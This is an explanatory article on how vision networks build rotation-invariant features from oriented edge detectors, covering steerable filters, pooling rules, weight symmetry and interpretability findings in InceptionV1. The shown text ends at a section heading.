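# Rotation invariance in vision networks: how edge detectors are combined into invariant features and how this is measured

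## What rotation invariance means and which parts of a vision network bear on it

A function is rotation invariant if its output stays the same when its input rotates. In computer vision the input is an image, and the function can be a whole neural network, one of its layers, or a single detector inside it. Engineers want rotation invariance when orientation doesn't affect the correct answer, such as when identifying a ship in a satellite photograph. Researchers who study the insides of networks also want to know how it arises. The first layers of a trained vision network respond mostly to edges at particular angles, yet features in later layers, and often the final answer, change little when the image turns, so some step in between must discard the angle.

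### From pixels to units

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one brightness per pixel. A convolutional neural network, long the standard design for images, processes this grid with small filters. Each filter, or kernel, is a small grid of numbers called weights, whose values are set by training. The filter slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums, arranged by position, form a map of the filter's responses, called an output feature map in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016).

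*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, applies an edge filter to a small image. The image is six pixels high and eight wide, with white pixels (1) in the two outermost columns on each side and black pixels (0) in the four middle columns. The filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1, so each output is a pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. The output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. When the image is rotated by 90 degrees, the output is all zeros, because the filter detects vertical edges and the rotated image has only horizontal ones.

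A unit, or channel, is one such learned detector together with the step that follows the sum. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, describes each of the network's units as a weighted sum of units in the previous layer followed by a ReLU, the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Activity in an earlier unit excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In the example above, ReLU keeps the 1 and replaces the −1 with 0, so the unit responds only where white lies to the left of black. Detecting the opposite boundary requires a second unit with the signs reversed.

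Each entry in a map depends on only a patch of the original image, called the unit's receptive field, which grows with depth. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, tested a network whose first-layer filters covered 10 × 10 pixels. Combining 2 × 2 neighbouring responses widened the field to 11 × 11, and a second layer of the same design widened it to 31 × 31. Only deeper units cover enough of the image to respond to a circle or an eye, because a first-layer unit's field fits just a piece of an edge.

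Pooling combines several responses into one, usually by taking their sum, average or maximum. It ordinarily replaces each small block of a map with a single number. If the strongest response moves one place but stays inside its block, the maximum does not change, so pooling provides some invariance to small shifts. Stride is the distance the filter moves between outputs. A stride of 2 also shrinks the map, giving the same result as moving one pixel at a time and keeping every second output. Many layers add a border of zeros, called padding, to offset the pixels lost at the edges. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that without padding, ten layers of 5 × 5 filters cut a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, removing 30% of it. For input width i, filter width k, stride s and padding p on each side, the output width is ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, so a filter 3 pixels wide with stride 2 and padding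 1 turns 5 pixels into 3.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into a grid of square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers with one shared set of weights. Its layers then update each list through self-attention, a weighted sum over all the patches in which the content of the patches determines the weighting (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*).

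### Edge detectors, shifts and turns

The two-weight filter is about the crudest possible edge detector. Trained networks mostly contain smoother ones, known as Gabor filters, which have a few parallel stripes of positive and negative weights that fade out towards the rim. A Gabor filter's response is largest when a light-dark boundary or a stripe in the image lies along the filter's own stripes, and it shrinks as the boundary tilts away. At a right angle the response is close to zero, because the positive and negative stripes then cover equal amounts of light. On a smooth ramp of brightness, the two-weight filter's response falls with the cosine of the angle, to 87% of its maximum at 30°, 50% at 60° and zero at 90°.

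Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that a network without convolution, in which every first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel, learns Gabor filters repeated at different positions, angles and sizes. Convolution makes the copies at different positions unnecessary because it applies each filter at every position, but the copies at different angles remain.

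A little algebra shows why. Write x(p) for the pixel at position p and w(q) for the weight at offset q from the filter's centre, so that the map is

y(p) = Σ_q w(q) · x(p + q).

When an image is shifted by t, each patch of pixels moves unchanged to a new place, where the same weights are applied to it. The new map is therefore y(p − t), the old map shifted by t. When the image is rotated, each patch moves and also rotates, but the weights do not. The response at the patch's new place equals the original image's response, at the old place, to the filter rotated by the same angle in the opposite direction. The response therefore changes unless that rotation leaves the weights unchanged.

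Even when an image is only shifted, the feature map does not always shift to match. With a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift in the image corresponds to half a step in the map, which has only whole steps. Kayhan (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, also found that convolutional layers can use the image border to encode absolute position, even far from the border, because their receptive fields are so large.

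### Invariance, equivariance, groups and orbits

Let x be an image, g a rotation, gx the rotated image and f any function of the image. Then f is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every image and every rotation under consideration. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is a known operation on the responses, the same one for all images. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, treat invariance as the special case in which g′ does nothing. The operation g′ need not resemble a rotation, a point that Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, stress. It only has to be predictable.

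A simple example of a rotation-invariant filter is a 3 × 3 dot detector with 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight places around it. If white is 1 and black is 0, a white pixel on black under the centre gives 8, and a uniform patch gives 0. A white patch with its right-hand column black gives 8 − 5 = 3, and it still gives 3 after any quarter turn because the ring of −1s maps onto itself. A 45° turn would move the corner weights off the grid, so the invariance is only approximate at that angle. The invariance also holds only for turns about the filter's own centre. When the whole image turns, a dot near the rim moves to a new position and the detector's output map turns with the image, so the map is equivariant and its maximum is invariant.

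Four edge detectors illustrate equivariance. They respond to edges with the light side on the left, top, right and bottom, and a patch might give the responses (5, 1, 0, 0) in that order. Rotating the patch a quarter turn clockwise moves the light side from the left to the top, and the responses become (0, 5, 1, 0), so g′ shifts the list by one place. Trained networks contain many families of such detectors, though their members match only approximately. ReLU preserves the equivariance because it acts on each unit separately, so applying it before or after the shift gives the same result. This relies on a code in which rotation only reorders the responses. Lippmann and Hamprecht give a counterexample in which two numbers are the coordinates of an arrow. A half turn takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which ReLU changes to (0, 0), so the arrow's direction is lost.

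Any claim of rotation invariance depends on which rotations it covers. Mathematicians usually require these to form a group, which means that combining any two gives another member, the combination is associative, and the set contains an identity and an inverse for each member. The quarter turns 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form the rotation group C4. Adding mirror flips gives a dihedral group with four rotations and four reflections. The rotations through every angle in the plane form the group SO(2). Rotations of up to 90° either way do not form a group, since two turns of 60° make 120°. C4 is practical on a square pixel grid because a quarter turn moves each pixel exactly onto a pixel position. Most other angles require interpolation between pixels, which slightly alters the image before any network receives it.

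*Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) defines the orbit of an image as the set of all its rotated versions, {gx : g in G}. Under C4, most images have an orbit of four images, a capital H has an orbit of two, and a plus sign has an orbit of one. Every image belongs to exactly one orbit, and a function is invariant if and only if it gives the same output for all images in the same orbit.

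### Units, layers and answers

"Rotation invariant" can describe a unit, a layer or a network's final answer, and one can be invariant when another is not. Kvinge and colleagues split a network into a feature extractor f₁ and a classifier f₂ that works on its output. If f₁ is invariant, the whole network is too, because f₂ receives the same input for every rotated copy of an image. But the network can be invariant even when f₁ is not, as the four edge detectors show. Neither the individual detectors nor the list of their outputs is invariant, but a unit in the next layer with equal weights on all four receives a total of 6 both before and after the turn. A layer can therefore contain an invariant feature even if none of its units is invariant. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, defines features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of units, and the sum of the four detectors is one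 such direction.

The final answer is the weakest evidence of the three, because a classifier reports the class with the highest score, and a rotation can change all the scores considerably without changing which is highest. Exact invariance in an early layer is certain to persist through later layers, but near invariance may not, because small differences can grow from layer to layer.

A network should not be rotation invariant at every layer. In an example from Worrall and colleagues, if the wing detectors in a middle layer discard orientation, later layers cannot distinguish a butterfly from a jumble with its wings turned past any natural position. Equivariant middle layers preserve orientation information, and pooling can remove it at the end.

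### Why selectivity counts too

A unit whose weights are all zero gives the same response to every image, rotated or not, so it satisfies f(gx) = f(x) perfectly but cannot distinguish one image from another. A measure of invariance therefore has to be paired with a measure of selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to some images and not to others.

Goodfellow and colleagues scored a unit's invariance relative to how often it fires on random inputs. They set each unit's threshold so that the unit exceeds it on about 1% of random inputs, a global firing rate G of 0.01. Then they slightly transformed inputs that drove the unit near its maximum and recorded the share L for which it still exceeded the threshold. The score is L/G. A unit that fires for 80% of the rotated versions scores 0.8/0.01 = 80, while a unit that fires for everything scores 1/1 = 1.

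Kvinge and colleagues measured how much image classifiers' output probabilities changed when the images were rotated by 45°. By this measure, untrained networks with random weights were far more invariant than trained ones, probably because an untrained network's output barely depends on its input. When they instead measured the change in internal features, divided by the typical distance between the features of different images, the random networks were clearly less invariant than the trained ones.

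Selectivity is a matter of degree, and pooling reduces it. Summing the four edge detectors gives 6 for both (5, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 0), although the second patch is not a rotation of the first. Taking the maximum separates them, giving 5 and 3. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) shows more generally that pooling over a group gives invariance with any fixed nonlinearity, and that using enough different nonlinearities side by side can restore selectivity. The sum and maximum together still do not separate (5, 1, 0, 0) from (5, 0, 0, 1), the responses to its mirror image. *Selective Disk Bispectrum* (2025) calls a function a complete invariant if it gives equal outputs only for members of the same orbit, which is the strictest standard of selectivity.

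### Tasks where orientation matters

Even a complete invariant can cause errors on some tasks. A 6 turned through 180° is a 9, so both lie in one orbit, and an invariant classifier must give them the same label. If each digit makes up a tenth of the data, the classifier gets at least a tenth of all images wrong. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves the general form of this bound and tests it by comparing an ordinary convolutional network with one invariant to quarter turns and mirror flips. The figures are percentages of digits classified correctly.

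| Digits and network | 6 | 9 | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary | 94.93 | 96.13 | 96.62 |
| Printed, invariant | 63.08 | 76.17 | 92.50 |
| Handwritten, ordinary | 97.99 | 96.81 | 98.21 |
| Handwritten, invariant | 93.71 | 95.34 | 96.15 |

The invariant network scored above the theoretical ceiling of 90% on printed digits, probably because a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6 in some fonts. The two differ more in handwriting, so invariance reduces accuracy less there.

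Photographs pose a milder version of the problem. The sky is usually above the ground, so a blue area at the top of a picture means something different from a blue area at the bottom. Kvinge and colleagues remark that ImageNet, a photograph collection used to train many vision networks, has very few upside-down dogs or vehicles. Training on it puts little pressure on a network to become fully invariant, and a fully invariant network would lose a useful clue. Romero and Lohit (2021), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, argue that the right amount of invariance differs by layer, because the edges in a face occur at every angle but the whole face appears upright or somewhat tilted. They designed networks that learn how wide a range of angles each layer should cover.

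### Turning in the picture and turning in depth

Everything so far concerns rotation in the image plane, like turning a photograph on a table. Turning the object itself so that a new side faces the camera is different, because the new picture can't always be worked out from the old one alone. For example, a mug whose handle is hidden behind it looks the same whether the handle points straight back or slightly to one side. After a quarter turn of the mug, the two cases give different pictures.

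Legendre, Dao Duc and Miolane (2022), in *Defining an action of SO(d)-rotations on images generated by projections*, made this precise for images that add up an object's density along the line of sight, as in electron microscopy of molecules. Rotation in depth defines a proper group action on such images only if any two poses that give the same image still give the same image as each other after every further rotation, and objects in general do not meet that condition. The projection causes this problem, so it does not arise for data that record positions in space, such as the coordinates of a molecule's atoms. Three-dimensional rotations are a group action on such data, and the definitions above apply unchanged.

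Pose invariance can be confused with rotation invariance. *Zoom In* (Olah et al.) describes a pose-invariant dog-head unit in InceptionV1, whose circuit combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. Rotating a photograph of a left-facing head does not produce an upright right-facing one, so the unit's response to both is no evidence that it would respond to the same dog upside down.

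## Working out the weights that make an edge-based feature ignore rotation

A unit that adds up four edge detectors with equal weights gives the same total after a quarter turn, but the total may change after other rotations. The total also discards information besides the angle, so the unit cannot tell some shapes apart. Choosing the weights by hand shows which shapes these are and how close to exact the invariance can get.

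The network must apply a nonlinearity to the edge detectors' responses before pooling them. Without one, a weighted sum of several filters' responses is the response of a single filter, whose weights are the same weighted sum of the original filters' weights. If an edge filter and its copy rotated by 180° contribute equally to the sum, their positive and negative weights cancel, and the combined filter is all zeros. Squaring, ReLU and taking a maximum all prevent this cancellation, but they differ in how much the pooled response still varies with the edge's angle.

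### Two gradients and their magnitude

Take two filters at the same point. One measures how fast brightness rises from left to right, the other how fast it rises from bottom to top. Call their responses gx and gy. When the image turns anticlockwise by an angle φ about that point, the responses become

gx′ = gx cos φ − gy sin φ
gy′ = gx sin φ + gy cos φ.

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms and, since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, leaves gx² + gy². The gradient magnitude, √(gx² + gy²), is therefore exactly invariant to rotation by any angle. For example, a 30° rotation changes responses of (3, 4) to (0.60, 4.96), but the magnitude stays at 5.

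These formulas hold for any image if the filters are the two derivatives of a round blur. With a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, they are exact only on an even ramp of brightness. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, built on this property a general method for making filters at any orientation from weighted sums of a few fixed ones. Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, works through the simplest case, the derivative of a Gaussian blur. The derivative filter at angle θ is cos θ times the horizontal filter plus sin θ times the vertical one, and the responses combine in the same way. If the horizontal and vertical responses are 3 and 4, the response at angle θ is 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ, which peaks at 5 when θ is about 53°. The gradient magnitude, which is computed from only two filters, therefore equals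 the maximum response over all rotations of the filter.

### What ReLU units give instead

An ordinary convolutional unit doesn't square its inputs or take a square root, but it can add a pair of ReLU units with opposite signs, and ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. Adding four units, two for each gradient, gives |gx| + |gy|. In the example above, this sum is 7 before the 30° turn and 5.56 after it, about a fifth less. Over all angles, the sum for an edge of magnitude 5 ranges from 5 to 7.07.

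More orientations reduce the variation. Suppose there are N orientations spaced 180°/N apart, each with a pair of units of opposite sign, so that the 2N units point in evenly spaced directions around the full circle. Let the gradient have magnitude 1 and point at angle φ. Each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between its direction and φ, or zero if that angle exceeds 90°. The active units are then N units with adjacent directions.

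To add their responses, draw each active unit as an arrow of length 1. The total response is the length of the arrows' sum as measured along φ. Laid head to tail, the N arrows trace half the outline of a regular polygon with 2N sides, so their sum is the polygon's diameter, 1/sin(90°/N), and it points along the middle of the fan. If φ lies at an angle δ from that middle, then

total = cos δ / sin(90°/N).

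The angle δ never exceeds half the spacing, 90°/N, because beyond that point a unit at one end of the fan switches off and another switches on at the other end. The total is largest at δ = 0 and smallest at δ = 90°/N, and so

largest / smallest = 1 / cos(90°/N).

The ratio is 1.41 for two orientations, 1.08 for four and 1.02 for eight. Each doubling of the number of orientations cuts the ripple to about a quarter or less, but no finite number removes it. The peaks fall midway between two detectors' angles when N is even and on the detectors' own angles when N is odd.

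### How many filters exact invariance takes

Squares do cancel exactly if there are enough filters, and Freeman's thesis shows how many are needed. Around a circle centred on the filter, the weights vary with angle as a sum of waves, each with a whole number of cycles per turn. The number of filters needed to reproduce every rotation equals the number of frequencies in that sum, counting positive and negative frequencies separately and a constant part as one. A cosine has frequencies +1 and −1, so it needs two filters. A squared cosine has 0, +2 and −2, so it needs three. A cubed cosine needs four. Sharper tuning requires more filters, as the response falls to half at 60° for the cosine, 45° for its square and 37° for its cube.

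*Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992) connected the number of rotated copies of a filter to invariance. If there are enough evenly spaced copies to reproduce all the filter's rotations, the sum of their squared responses at a point stays the same when the image turns about that point. With two perpendicular derivative filters, this sum is the squared gradient magnitude.

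With too few rotated copies of a second-derivative filter, the sum of their squared responses changes as a line rotates. Each copy responds to a straight line in proportion to the squared cosine of the angle between the filter and the line. Two copies at right angles give squared responses that total 1 when the line matches one of them, but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when it lies at 45° to both. Three copies 60° apart give 1 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 1.125 when the line matches one of them, and 0.5625 + 0.5625 + 0 = 1.125 when the line is turned by 30°.

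The same reasoning explains the ripple in the ReLU sum. The absolute value of a cosine has a corner where it touches zero, and a curve with a corner contains infinitely many frequencies. Adding N copies cancels the low frequencies and leaves some of the high ones, which are weak.

### Sum against maximum

Detectors deeper in a network usually have narrower tuning than a cosine, which makes the choice of pooling rule matter more. A realistic example has ten detectors spaced 36° apart, since Olah and colleagues count ten rotated copies of the curve detector in InceptionV1. If, for illustration, each detector has a Gaussian tuning curve with a standard deviation of 20°, a curve d degrees from the preferred angle produces a response of exp(−d²/800). A curve midway between the preferred angles of two adjacent detectors is 18° from each, so both respond at 0.67.

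The table compares three ways of pooling the ten responses. The last column is for a patch of texture that excites all ten detectors weakly, at 0.14 each.

| Pooling rule | Curve at a detector's angle | Curve midway | Fall | Weak texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1% | 1.40 |
| Root of summed squares | 1.04 | 0.94 | 9% | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.14 |

The sum barely changes as the curve rotates, because neighbouring detectors respond more as one responds less. But it gives the texture the same score as a perfect curve, although the texture matches no detector well. Two curves crossing in one patch would score about twice as much as one, and a single curve at half contrast would score half as much. The maximum is seven times higher for the curve than for the texture and doesn't increase when a second curve is added, but it drops a lot when the curve's orientation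 falls between those of two detectors.

The sum stays flatter under rotation when the detectors' tuning curves overlap more. If their standard deviation is 10° instead of 20°, neighbouring detectors barely respond at each detector's peak, and the sum falls by 61% midway between peaks. The maximum of the responses falls by 80%. A network can restore the invariance by using more detectors or more broadly tuned ones.

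In a standard convolutional network, a sum over orientations is much easier to build than a maximum. Max-pooling layers compare positions within one channel, not different orientations at one position. ReLU units can compute the maximum of two non-negative responses, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), but ten responses need four rounds of comparison, whereas a sum takes one unit. A trained network would therefore probably use sums more than maxima, perhaps with negative weights from texture detectors to recover some selectivity.

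### Why pooling each position separately accepts scrambled shapes

Pooling over orientation at every position and then looking for a pattern in the result fails to produce an invariant shape detector, because the pooled map no longer shows which way each edge runs. The butterfly detector whose wing detectors discard orientation fails for the same reason.

Four positions around a centre, at the top, right, bottom and left, each hold a short line that is either horizontal (H) or vertical (V). A crude circle has H at the top and bottom and V at the sides. Swapping H and V gives a starburst, in which all four lines point at the centre. The columns below show the total after pooling over orientation at each position, the number of horizontal and vertical lines regardless of position, and a score that adds 1 for each line running round the centre and subtracts 1 for each line pointing at it.

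| Top, right, bottom, left | Pooled at each position | Count of H and V | Round minus pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, V, H, V (circle) | 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| V, H, V, H (starburst) | 4 | 2 and 2 | −4 |
| H, H, V, V (scrambled) | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| H, H, H, H (parallel) | 4 | 4 and 0 | 0 |

Pooling at each position gives 4 for all sixteen possible arrangements. Counting orientations across the whole patch distinguishes some of them, but six, including the circle and the starburst, still have the same count. *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification* (2014), a paper on recognising textures at any position and angle, explains that an operator can give the same output for two different images if it separates the orientations and then makes each one insensitive to position independently, because it ignores how position and orientation are related. The paper instead builds the invariance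 to shifts and rotations jointly.

Pooling again at every layer adds to the loss. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) deals with scattering transforms, which are layered networks with fixed wave-like filters instead of learned ones. When such a network has several layers, averaging over rotations separately in each one removes information about the angles between one layer's filters and the next. A single layer has only one filter angle, so averaging over it doesn't cause this loss.

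### Weights that depend only on an angle difference

The last column of the table separates the circle from the other fifteen arrangements, and its weights follow a rule that works at every angle. Describe each input to the later unit by three numbers: its distance r from the unit's centre, its position angle α around that centre, and the angle θ at which its preferred line runs. Let a(r, α, θ) be the detector's response and W(r, α, θ) its weight. The unit computes

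R = Σ W(r, α, θ) · a(r, α, θ).

Turning the image by φ about the centre moves each piece of line from α to α + φ and also tilts it from θ to θ + φ. The new total is

R′ = Σ W(r, α + φ, θ + φ) · a(r, α, θ).

The two totals agree for every possible set of responses only if W(r, α + φ, θ + φ) = W(r, α, θ) for every φ. Setting φ = −α makes the position angle zero and leaves

W(r, α, θ) = w(r, θ − α).

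The weight may depend only on the distance from the centre and on the edge angle minus the position angle. The centre has no position angle, so all orientations there must have the same weight.

w determines what the unit detects. If w is largest at a difference of 90°, the preferred lines run at right angles to the spokes, like the rim of a wheel, and the unit detects circles. If w is largest at 0°, the lines run along the spokes and the unit detects lines diverging from a point. A peak at 45° gives a spiral detector. Its mirror image has a peak at −45°, so the spiral detector ignores rotation but not reflection. InceptionV1 contains a small circle detector and a diverging-line detector built from line-like units.

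The rule is a special case of the one Olah and colleagues give for equivariant networks: the weight from feature a to feature b equals the weight from T(a) to T(b), where T is the transformation. Rotation leaves an invariant output unchanged, so T(b) is b, and every rotated copy of an input must have the same weight at its correspondingly rotated position. Olah and colleagues found that ordinary trained networks approximately follow the general rule without anyone imposing it.

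On a pixel grid, the rule can hold exactly only for quarter turns. A 3 × 3 kernel applied to four line orientations has 32 weights outside its centre, and quarter turns leave eight of them free to choose, four for the corner pixels and four for the side pixels. If the corners were no farther from the centre than the sides, the rule could also hold for 45° turns, which would leave only four free weights, one for each angle difference.

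Each piece of line adds an amount that depends on its distance from the centre and its tilt relative to its spoke, but not on where the other pieces are. One piece can therefore move round the centre without changing the total, as long as it turns to keep the same tilt relative to its spoke. This is a minor problem for detecting circles, where half a circle at double contrast scores as much as a whole one, but it makes the method unusable for a letter T or a face. The unit would respond just as strongly to a face with an eye moved round to the chin.

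### Pooling whole templates

For shapes like these, the network must check the arrangement before it discards the angle. It does this by building a complete detector for the shape at one orientation, making rotated copies of that detector, and pooling their outputs. A circuit that detects each version of a thing separately and then merges the detectors is a union over cases.

Write T_φ for the template rotated by φ. Each copy uses the same weights with the positions and the preferred edge angles turned together:

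T_φ = ReLU( Σ W(r, α − φ, θ − φ) · a(r, α, θ) − b ).

The threshold b is high enough that a few matching parts aren't enough to activate a copy. An upright T activates one copy, a T on its side activates another, and a T with its stem attached in the wrong place ideally activates none. As with the four edge detectors, rotating the image by the angle between neighboring copies only reorders their responses, so the sum and maximum stay the same.

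The nonlinearity has to come before the pooling here as well. Without the ReLU and its threshold, adding the rotated templates gives a single filter whose weights are the average over all the rotations. That filter satisfies the angle-difference rule but has the same weakness, in that its response no longer depends on how the parts fit together.

*Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) gives a short proof of rotation invariance for whole networks that use group convolution to keep a response for each orientation up to the last layer. Rotating the image rotates every map in such a layer and shifts the orientation index. Taking the maximum over orientations removes the effect of the shift, leaving a rotated copy of the original pooled map. Pooling that map over all positions then removes the rotation, so the output is invariant. Averaging over orientations instead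 of taking the maximum works in the same way.

The drawback is the number of copies needed. A template's outermost parts move the farthest when it turns, so they limit how much rotation each copy tolerates. If these parts lie 10 pixels from the centre and can be 2 pixels out of place before the match fails, each copy tolerates about 11° either way, and covering the full circle takes about 16 copies. Doubling the radius with the same tolerance doubles the number of copies. A circle detector needs no copies, so it takes far less computation for the shapes it can handle. Template pooling is also only approximately invariant, because its response dips at angles between copies, as it does for any other pooled set.

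### The same idea in models of the visual cortex

The idea of pooling over detectors for different versions of a pattern began as a proposal about brains and was later used to build networks. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots, slits and edges of light on a screen. They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight boundaries between them, much like the positive and negative stripes of an edge filter. For fields with a narrow central strip, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly reduced or abolished the response.

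The other 70 cells were complex. One of them responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field 3° across, whereas a simple cell would have needed the slit in one place. Hubel and Wiesel tentatively suggested that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation at staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least some of them. This arrangement tolerates shifts but not rotation, since every input shares one orientation. They also imagined higher-order cells that would respond to a form wherever it appeared, and remarked that a separate detector for every position and every distortion would be uneconomical. Using a separate template for every rotation has the same problem.

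An edge detector's response depends on the pattern's phase as well as its angle and position. Phase describes whether the pattern is a light-to-dark edge, a dark-to-light edge or something in between, such as a line. The gradient magnitude, for instance, is zero at the centre of a thin symmetrical line, because brightness there is neither rising nor falling. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, solved this problem with two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. For a striped pattern at phase p, one filter gives A cos p and the other A sin p. Squaring and adding these gives A² at every phase, by the same identity that made the gradient magnitude invariant to angle.

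Adelson and Bergen, who were studying motion, plotted a moving bar's position against time, which gives a slanted stripe whose slant depends on the bar's speed. Their energy unit responds equally to a dark or a light bar moving in its preferred direction and gives a steady output as a grating drifts past, but it remains selective for the slant. Freeman's thesis later combined the energy measure with steering, so that three filters for one phase and four for the other are enough to measure energy at any orientation.

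Hierarchical models of object recognition extended the simple-to-complex scheme to higher levels by alternating two kinds of stage. One kind matches a template with a weighted sum, which makes the features more specific. The other takes the maximum over copies of a feature at different positions and sizes, which makes the features more tolerant of changes in position and size. A maximum works better here than a sum, which grows when a larger stimulus excites more of the copies or when there is clutter elsewhere in the field. Pooling over position and size doesn't make a feature invariant to rotation in the image plane, but taking the maximum over rotated copies would.

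Ecker, Sinz and colleagues note in *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* that classical banks of oriented filters and energy models predict cortical responses to natural images poorly. They fitted recordings from 6,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex with a network that extracts every feature at several orientations. The network predicted the responses better than an ordinary convolutional network with the same number of feature maps, and many neurons shared features that differed from the textbook Gabor filter.

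## Finding rotation circuits in a trained network by reading its weights

A unit that adds up oriented parts responds the same way at every rotation only if its weights depend on the angle between each part's orientation and its position around the centre. Ordinary networks don't have this rule built in and learn from labelled photographs alone. Between 2018 and 2021, a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, looked for such patterns in the weights of InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier trained on ImageNet. They found many, after first working out what the units at both ends of each weight detect.

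### Naming the units and displaying their weights

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Each pair of input and output channels has a small grid of weights, which researchers draw as a picture with one colour for excitation and another for inhibition. In the first layer these pictures are easy to read because the input channels are red, green and blue. In a later layer the input might be channel 119 of the layer before, and the picture can't be interpreted until someone finds out what that channel detects. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the stored values need names before the instructions make sense.

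Researchers name the units using feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's response. The patterns in the finished picture are there because they excite the unit. The researchers check this picture against the photographs that excite the unit most, then group units that seem to detect the same thing at different angles into a rotated family. The range of angles a family has to cover depends on the pattern's symmetry. Curve detectors need the full 360°, line detectors repeat after 180°, and detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90°.

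The team sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers by hand and regarded some of the resulting groups as categories of convenience. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

Once the units in two families are sorted by angle, the weights between them can be laid out as a table of small pictures, with a row for each earlier unit and a column for each later one. In a rotation circuit, the picture rotates from cell to cell as the units' angles change. A single clear picture could be a coincidence, but the same picture at ten different angles is hard to explain as one.

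Many of InceptionV1's larger filters come after a bottleneck, a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the previous layer to far fewer channels to save computation. Bottleneck channels often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and read the product, called expanded weights, although this leaves out the ReLU between the two steps. Each unit still has too many inputs to inspect, so they usually look at the largest weights or apply non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates the weights from many input channels using a few fixed mixtures of channels.

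### From Gabor filters to circles

InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, so when ReLU sets one filter's output to zero at an edge, the other responds.

The second layer, conv2d1, is a 1 × 1 convolution, so a single weight connects each pair of channels. A unit can therefore combine different filters at one point but cannot compare neighbouring points. The layer's complex Gabor units have positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including both filters of an opposite-sign pair. They respond to an edge whichever side is dark and tolerate small changes in its position, much like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded in cats. This early union over cases keeps the angle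 of the edge, so InceptionV1 discards contrast sign before orientation.

Shapes first appear in conv2d2, whose filters cover 3 × 3 positions. About a quarter of its units prefer a single long line to a striped Gabor pattern. Others respond to corners, diverging lines or tiny curves, and one responds to a tiny circle. These units respond moderately to incomplete versions of the shapes they detect. For example, a curve detector responds somewhat to a straight edge along part of the curve.

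In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) followed curve units through four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. The curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond to curves at one orientation and also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180°, which the paper calls an echo. The ten main curve detectors in mixed3b have no echo and respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

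A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in mixed3a to each curve detector in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues show that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The mixed3b detector therefore responds most when short pieces of curve lie along the whole arc. When the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way suppresses the mixed3b detector. This suppression probably removes the echo.

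Circle detectors and evolute detectors both combine curve detectors from all around a centre. At each position, a circle detector has a positive weight from the detector for a curve that bends around the centre, while an evolute detector has one from the detector for a curve that bends away from it. These two curves differ in orientation by 180°. Line detectors alone would separate the two shapes poorly, because a line looks the same after a 180° rotation.

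Olah and colleagues found these arrangements repeated at several sizes. Small curves from conv2d2 form a small circle detector in mixed3a. Medium curves form an evolute detector in mixed3b, and large curves form both a large circle detector and a large evolute detector in mixed4a.

### Circuits that create, remove or preserve orientation

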